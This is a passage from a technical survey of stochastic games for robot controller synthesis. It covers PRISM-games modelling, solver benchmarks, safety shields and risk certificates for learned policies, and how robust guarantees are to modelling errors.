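An automaton can check these rules symbol by symbol. Neither controller knows how many requests the other has received, so each must be ready for both comparisons. By induction, each controller's i-th answer must be the i-th configuration of the real computation. The controllers can therefore win if and only if the machine never halts, and no algorithm can decide in general whether it halts.

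If the controllers shared their observations, they could avoid simulating anything beyond the first step. They would both give the starting configuration when they were level, and when one was ahead, it would give the successor while the other gave the starting configuration. Letting controllers exchange all their observations therefore makes the problem solvable again, provided that the messages arrive in time.

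The problem also becomes decidable if the controllers' information is ordered, so that each one sees everything the next one sees. The three-player game that Chatterjee and colleagues obtain from their gadget has this form, since one of the two cooperating players sees the whole graph. In longer chains, each additional level can add another exponential to the running time.

### Agents with their own objectives

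When agents' objectives differ but aren't directly opposed, treating the other agents as adversaries can rule out solutions that suit everyone. A Nash equilibrium assigns each agent a strategy such that no agent gains by changing only its own.

Suppose two robots reach a narrow crossing at the same time, and each can go or yield. A robot gets 1 for crossing first, 0.8 for crossing second and 0 for a collision. If both yield, each gets 0.5. In two equilibria, one robot goes and the other yields. In a third, each robot goes with probability 5/13, and they collide with probability of about 0.15.

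An equilibrium is therefore much weaker than a winning strategy. It need not be safe, and it offers no guarantee if another agent deviates or if two agents change their strategies together. For example, if each robot's programmer expects the equilibrium in which their own robot goes first, the robots collide every time.

A designer can exclude bad equilibria by setting a minimum payoff for each agent. In the crossing example, a minimum of 0.8 leaves only the two equilibria without collisions. Asadi and Chatterjee extend their certificates to this problem for memoryless strategies in turn-based games with any number of agents, who receive payoffs when the play ends. If an equilibrium with the required payoffs exists, a short certificate describes one that meets all conditions up to a small error ε. To check the certificate, an algorithm takes each agent in turn, fixes the other agents' strategies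 and verifies that this agent can't gain more than ε by deviating. The whole check takes polynomial time.

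## Tools, case studies and errors in the model

PRISM-games extends the probabilistic model checker PRISM to stochastic games. An engineer writes the game in a text file and adds a query about what some of the players can achieve, and the tool computes a probability and a strategy. The result is a guarantee about the game in the file, and whether it holds for the real system depends on how well the file describes that system.

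### From a text file to a controller

The original corridor looks like this in the PRISM-games language:

```
smg
player robot    [direct], [detour], [stop]  endplayer
player vehicle  [yields], [blocks]          endplayer

module corridor
  s : [0..3] init 0;   // 0 = s0, 1 = e, 2 = goal, 3 = crash
  [direct] s=0  -> 0.9:(s'=2) + 0.1:(s'=3);
  [detour] s=0  -> (s'=1);
  [yields] s=1  -> (s'=2);
  [blocks] s=1  -> 0.5:(s'=2) + 0.5:(s'=0);
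  [stop]   s>=2 -> true;
endmodule

label "goal" = (s=2);
```

Each command starts with a label, followed by the condition under which it applies and the possible new values of s with their probabilities. The player blocks assign each label to a player. The chance vertices c1 and c2 don't need separate states because each command has its own distribution. Larger models consist of several modules that run in parallel and synchronise through shared labels, as *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022) describes.

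Queries use rPATL, a temporal logic for stating what a coalition of players can guarantee. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩P≥q[ψ] holds in a state if the players in C have a strategy that satisfies ψ with probability at least q, whatever the other players do. In the tool's notation, F means "eventually".

| Query | Answer at s0 |
|---|---|
| `<<robot>> P>=0.99 [ F "goal" ]` | true |
| `<<robot>> Pmax=? [ F "goal" ]` | 1 |
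| `<<robot>> R{"moves"}min=? [ F "goal" ]` | 4 |

The third query computes the lowest expected number of commands until arrival and needs a reward named "moves" that counts the commands. By default, a play that never arrives counts as infinitely long, so any risk of a crash makes the expectation infinite, and the robot has to detour. Each pass takes two commands, and the robot needs two passes on average against a vehicle that always blocks.

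An engineer can change the coalition in a query without changing the model. If the vehicle can wait at e, the value is 0.9 for the robot alone and 1 for the robot and the vehicle together. The difference measures how much the robot depends on cooperation. *Partially-Observable Security Games for Automating Attack-Defense Analysis* (2022) explains that in computer security, such a query can determine whether a defender can keep the probability of a successful attack below 0.1.

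According to *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games*, PRISM-games doesn't support parity objectives. For requirements about finite behaviour, the engineer can add an automaton to the model as an extra variable. For example, a variable b can count the vehicle's blocks, capped at two. The query for reaching goal with b at most 1 then gives 0.95, the value found earlier for "arrive, with at most one block".

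In *Symbolic Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Turn-based Stochastic Games* (2022), Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues first use graph analysis to find the states with value 0 or 1, then use value iteration to compute the values of the remaining states. The strategy is a table of the actions whose value matches the optimum in each state. At run time, the controller reads the current state, looks up an action in the table and carries it out.

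If the robot and the vehicle can both wait, this table would also list waiting at s0, which has the same value as going direct but never gets the robot to the goal. PRISM-games can verify a computed strategy in a second run, which would reveal the problem.

### State explosion

The number of states grows quickly with the number of components. Two vehicles on a 20-by-20 grid have 160,000 joint positions, before the model includes anything else about them. In the benchmark *avoid*, in which an intruder tries to evade an observer, doubling the side of the grid from 10 to 20 raises the number of states from 106,524 to 1,436,404.

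Kwiatkowska and colleagues compared PRISM-games' explicit engine, which stores every state and transition, with a new symbolic one. The symbolic engine uses decision diagrams whose end nodes hold numbers, so it can store probabilities. For an 8.7-million-state model of a robot navigating near a human, the symbolic engine built the game in 2.7 seconds, while the explicit engine took almost three hours. At 17 million states, the explicit engine ran out of memory, but the symbolic one built and solved the game in under three minutes.

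The symbolic engine was often slower at value iteration. It took 6,636 seconds to solve a scheduling problem with 9.6 million states, compared with 1,934 for the explicit engine. A decision diagram stays small only if many states share the same value, and value iteration tends to give states different values. Strategies stayed compact, however, and the one for the largest *avoid* model took 0.4 megabytes instead of 5.5.

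### Other solvers

*Playing Games with your PET* (Meggendorfer and Weininger, 2024) presents a version of the Partial Exploration Tool that solves stochastic games with reachability, safety and average-reward objectives. The tool can build the whole game or explore only the states that good strategies are likely to visit. For example, when a device picks a network address, its choice after ten collisions in a row hardly affects the result, so the tool can assume the worst outcome from that point and leave the states beyond it unexplored.

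PET's lower and upper bounds guarantee its precision, which matters in practice. Tempest, a competing tool, gave wrong answers on 6 of the 13 games with known values, including 0.0003 instead of 0.481 for a dice game. PRISM-games also gave 6 wrong answers, but none was off by more than two millionths. Tempest was about 2.5 times as fast as PET on the models that both solved, but it failed on 13 models that PET solved, while PET failed on one that Tempest solved.

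*Widest path* algorithms avoid the search for end components. *Widest Path Games and Maximality Inheritance in Bounded Value Iteration* (2025) measures a path to the target by the lowest upper estimate among its actions, and lets the two players compete over this number. In the corridor where both can wait, waiting at s0 has an upper estimate of 1. But the vehicle can make the detour useless by waiting, so every path from s0 to goal must eventually take the direct route, whose estimate is 0.9. The upper bound at s0 therefore falls to 0.9 immediately.

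The table gives times in seconds from that paper. The model sizes come from Kwiatkowska and colleagues and from earlier work on the cloud model. The 2018 method is the bounded value iteration that repairs end components. A dash means no result within ten minutes.

| Model | States | 2018 method | PET | Widest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| avoid, 20 × 20, exit | 1,436,404 | – | 105 | 110 |
| investors, 2 and 40 | 2,041,690 | 167 | 86 | 271 |
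| hallway, 10 × 10 | 400,000 | 12 | 10 | – |
| dice, 50 | 136,795 | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| cloud, 6 | 34,954 | – | – | 4 |

PET was the fastest on many models, partly because it is carefully engineered, while the widest path solver is a prototype. The benchmarks are also easy for their size. PET solved 43 of its 114 reachability problems by graph analysis, without any value updates, so running times often depend mainly on how fast a tool can read and build the model.

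### A robot arm and a human at the same table

*Stochastic Games for Interactive Manipulation Domains* (Muvvala, Wells and colleagues, 2024) used PRISM-games for a robot arm that moves blocks while a person may move them too. In one task, the robot has to build an arch by placing a blue block on top of two supports, but only after both supports are standing. In their example, a grasp fails with probability 0.1.

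The real interaction is continuous, so the researchers had to define turns. They treat grasping and placing as actions that nobody can interrupt, and give the person priority at all other times. The person can move any block to any location or hold it for a while.

Whether the robot can guarantee success depends heavily on how often the person may intervene. If the person gets one move for every robot move, they can undo everything, and the robot can't guarantee success. Earlier work on games without chance limited the total number of interventions, for example to 30. After the thirtieth, the robot would assume that the person had stopped for good, even though 30 interventions in a row suggest that the person will continue. Muvvala and colleagues also tried a model in which the person stops intervening with probability 0.05 at each state. The person still acts strategically in this model,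 but the robot can win.

PRISM-games spent most of its time building these models. With its usual input format, it could not handle more than three blocks and eight locations. A Python script that wrote out the transitions directly was about a hundred times faster. With five blocks and nine locations, the game had 2.3 million states and took 90 seconds to build and 678 seconds to solve. With a tenth location, the script ran out of memory.

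In a second experiment, a real robot arm played tic-tac-toe against a person. Both players had "trembling hands", so a marker could land in a free cell near the intended one. The robot opened in the centre whether it was maximising its own chance of winning or minimising the person's. After that, its strategies differed:

- To maximise its own chance, it preferred cells with few free neighbours, where its marker was less likely to land in the wrong place.
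- To minimise the person's chance, it left free cells around the person's best move, so that the person was more likely to miss.

Ordinary game search would find neither strategy, because it assumes every marker lands where the player wants it. A Markov decision process includes the slips but treats the person's choices as random, so it has no opponent who looks for the best reply. The experiment shows how the computed strategies behave, but Muvvala and colleagues don't report how often the strategies won.

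The corridor with waiting shows how much leaving the opponent out of the model can matter. Suppose that in past observations the vehicle yielded 70% of the time, blocked 20% and waited 10%. In a Markov decision process with these figures, the detour is optimal and succeeds with probability 1. But if the vehicle's planner waits until the robot has left, the detour never succeeds. In the game model, the direct route is optimal and guarantees a success probability of 0.9.

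### Shields for learned policies

A learned policy may perform well on average but give no guarantee. A shield is a filter between the policy and the machine that passes permitted actions through and replaces any others. To build one for the requirement "never crash" in the original corridor, a designer computes the winning region {s0, e, c2, goal} and forbids every robot action that may leave it. If a policy has learned to go direct because this is usually faster, the shield replaces that action with the detour.

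A shield that only forbids actions is enough for safety, but for reachability or repeated visits it could let a policy wait forever inside the winning region. Strategy templates prevent this by specifying groups of edges that the robot must keep using. *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* cites a 2026 shield by Anand and colleagues that uses templates to correct learned policies but gives only qualitative guarantees.

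A shield for a probability threshold must also keep small risks from adding up. Suppose a robot passes ten junctions, and at each it can take a safe road or a shortcut that destroys it with probability 0.05. A shield that permits any action whose survival probability is within 0.05 of the best would permit all ten shortcuts, and a robot that took them all would survive with probability 0.95^10, or about 0.6.

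Baier, Cauquil and colleagues, who wrote the 2026 paper on certificates, limit the total risk. Their certificate assigns each vertex v a number x(v) between 0 and 1, which bounds the risk of failure from there:

- x is 1 at every failed vertex, and at most 1 − λ at the start, where λ is the required probability.
- At an environment vertex, x is at least as large as at each successor.
- At a chance vertex, x is at least the average over the successors.
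- At a controller vertex, the controller must choose its next edge so that x doesn't rise on average.

The expected value of x therefore never rises during the play. Since x is 1 after a failure, the probability of failure is at most the starting value of x. In the junction example, the designer could let x fall in ten equal steps from 0.05 to 0. The robot may then take the shortcut at each junction with a probability of about 0.1.

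For the original corridor with λ = 0.95, one certificate has the values 0.05 at s0, 0.1 at c1, 0.025 at e and c2, and 0 at goal. If the robot goes direct with probability p, it needs

0.1p + 0.025(1 − p) ≤ 0.05,

so p can be anything up to 1/3, and the robot may choose a different p on every visit. With λ = 0.9, a similar certificate permits any p. The robot can then continue even if somebody closes the detour.

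### Templates that survive a change of plan

A certificate limits the risk but doesn't ensure progress, so Baier and colleagues combine it with a strategy template. They start from one memoryless strategy that meets the threshold and call a vertex failed if this strategy has no chance of winning from it. They then use linear programming to find a certificate that leaves the controller as much choice as possible. Finally, they produce the template using the gadget for chance vertices and a tool for games without chance. On models with up to 34,645 states, these steps took between a few seconds and about a minute, not counting the time to find the first strategy.

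They tested the combination on a simulated robot in a hallway. The robot had to cross a grid without getting stuck in a puddle, and then service a machine repeatedly for as long as a person kept using it. The initial strategy guaranteed success with a probability of about 0.86. Each possible move would cause a random amount of wear between 1 and 10, which the robot learned just before choosing. It then picked the move with the least wear among those that the certificate and the template allowed.

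Over 2,000 runs of 1,000 steps each, this reduced wear by 40% without lowering the required probability, and lowering it allowed larger reductions. If a robot could choose freely among three moves at every step, the average wear would fall from 5.5 to 3.25, or by 41%. The robot therefore had about as much freedom under the guarantee as it would with three options per step. The simulated person moved at random, so the test didn't check the guarantee against a hostile opponent.

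Turning a template into a strategy requires care with the edges that the controller may take only finitely often. The simplest method never uses them. To allow more behaviour, Phalakarn and colleagues give each permitted edge a weight and choose an edge at random, with probability proportional to its weight. Each time the controller takes one of the edges limited to finite use, they multiply that edge's weight by a constant α below 1. This does not always ensure that the controller takes the edge only finitely often with probability 1, although they conclude that it does.

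Suppose a guard robot can stay at its post or make a tour, and must eventually stay for good. With α = ½, the probability of starting another tour after k tours is 1/(2^k + 1) at every step. This probability doesn't change until the next tour, so the next tour always comes eventually, and the robot makes infinitely many. To prevent this, the weight has to shrink at every visit to the post, even if the robot stays. If the robot leaves with probability 2^−k at the kth visit, it makes at most one tour on average.

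Baier and colleagues give the correct condition. Along every play, the probabilities of taking the limited edges must add up to a finite number. For each group of required edges whose starting vertices recur, the probabilities of taking those edges must add up to infinity.

### An edge that the model left out

All these guarantees assume that the model contains every possible move. Suppose that at c2 in the original corridor, the robot crashes with probability one in a million, and that this probability comes out of the return to s0. Against a vehicle that always blocks, the probability x of arriving by always taking the detour satisfies

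x = ½ + (½ − 10^−6)·x,

so x = 1/(1 + 2·10^−6), or about 0.999998. The detour is still the best choice, but the robot no longer wins almost surely. In its first round, the loop for almost-sure reachability removes crash, c1, c2, e and s0, which leaves only goal. The robot can no longer surely avoid a crash either.

The table compares this change with a wrong probability on an edge already in the model. In the last column, the robot returns to s0 after each delivery and must make infinitely many deliveries.

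| Probabilities at c2: goal, s0, crash | Almost-sure arrival from s0 | Value of one delivery | Value of infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01, 0.99, 0 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.499999, 0.000001 | no | 0.999998 | 0 |
| 0.01, 0.989999, 0.000001 | no | 0.9999 | 0 |

In the second row, the estimate for goal is wrong by a factor of 50, but every qualitative answer stays the same. In the third row, a tiny omission changes the value of endless delivery from 1 to 0, because some delivery eventually ends in a crash. The first crash comes after about 500,000 deliveries on average, or roughly nine and a half years at one delivery every ten minutes. An operator who needs 1,000 deliveries has a 99.8% chance of getting them all.

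For a single delivery, the fall in the probability of success depends on how often the play passes the faulty vertex. If a strategy reaches its target after N moves on average, and each move has an unmodelled risk δ of failure, the probability of success falls by at most δN. The robot passes c2 twice on average, so its probability of success falls by about two in a million. In the earlier example of getting 40 heads in a row, success takes about 2.2 trillion tosses on average. A crash risk of one in a million per toss reduces the value from 1 to less than one in two million.

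### Wrong probabilities on known edges

As long as the model has the right edges, the value changes continuously with the probabilities. If each probability is off by a factor of at most 1 + r and the game has k chance vertices, the value is off by a factor of at most (1 + r)^(2k).

This is because, once each player fixes a pure memoryless strategy, the Markov chain tree theorem expresses the probability of ending in a winning bottom component as a quotient of two sums. Each term is a nonnegative product with at most one random transition per chance vertex, so the errors change each sum by a factor of at most (1 + r)^k, and the quotient by at most the square of that. The bound holds for every pair of such strategies, so it also holds for the value. Chatterjee's *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games* proves a similar bound even for games with simultaneous moves.

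A strategy that is optimal in the model is also close to optimal in reality. The value it guarantees in reality is at least the model's value divided by (1 + r)^(2k), and the model's value is at least the real value divided by the same factor.

In the corridor, k is 2, so errors of 1% change the value by about 4% at most. With 1,000 chance vertices, the same errors give a factor of more than 400 million, and the bound is too loose to be useful. The errors would have to stay below 0.001% to keep the factor near 1.02.

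Small errors can accumulate. Suppose a robot starts between a crash and a goal, 50 cells from each, and every move takes it one cell towards one or the other at random. If both directions are equally likely, it reaches the goal with probability 0.5. If the probability of moving towards the goal is 0.51, it reaches the goal with probability 0.88.

### Learning the probabilities

Estimating probabilities precisely takes a lot of data. To estimate a crash probability of 0.1 with a standard error equal to 1% of its value, an engineer needs 90,000 trials. For a probability of one in a million, the same relative precision takes about 10 billion trials.

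For rare failures, an upper limit is more practical. After N independent passes without a crash, the crash probability is below 3/N with 95% confidence. With 3,000 such passes through c2, the risk there is below 0.001, and if the other figures are right, the robot can deliver once with probability at least 0.998. Test data can support a threshold on the value in this way, but no number of passes can show that the risk is exactly zero. A claim of almost-sure winning also needs a reason why the missing edges are impossible, such as a barrier between the robot and the stairwell.

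If the data give only a range for a probability, the modeller can let the environment choose the value. For example, if the direct route succeeds with a probability between 0.85 and 0.95, the modeller replaces c1 with an environment vertex that leads to two chance vertices, one for each extreme. The result is still a turn-based stochastic game, so the same tools apply. In the version with waiting at e, the guarantee falls from 0.9 to 0.85. This bound is conservative because the environment may choose a different probability at each visit, while the real floor may be equally slippery every time.

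Reinforcement learning can find a strategy by trial and error without knowing the probabilities. Baier and colleagues used the reinforcement learning tool Mungojerrie to get their first strategy for parity objectives. Its learning method approaches an optimal strategy only in the limit, and on some games its results differed from those of the tool's own model checker. So they fixed the learned strategy in the game and used the model checker Storm to solve the opponent's remaining Markov decision process. This check gives a guaranteed probability of success for the learned strategy, but it requires a model with known probabilities.
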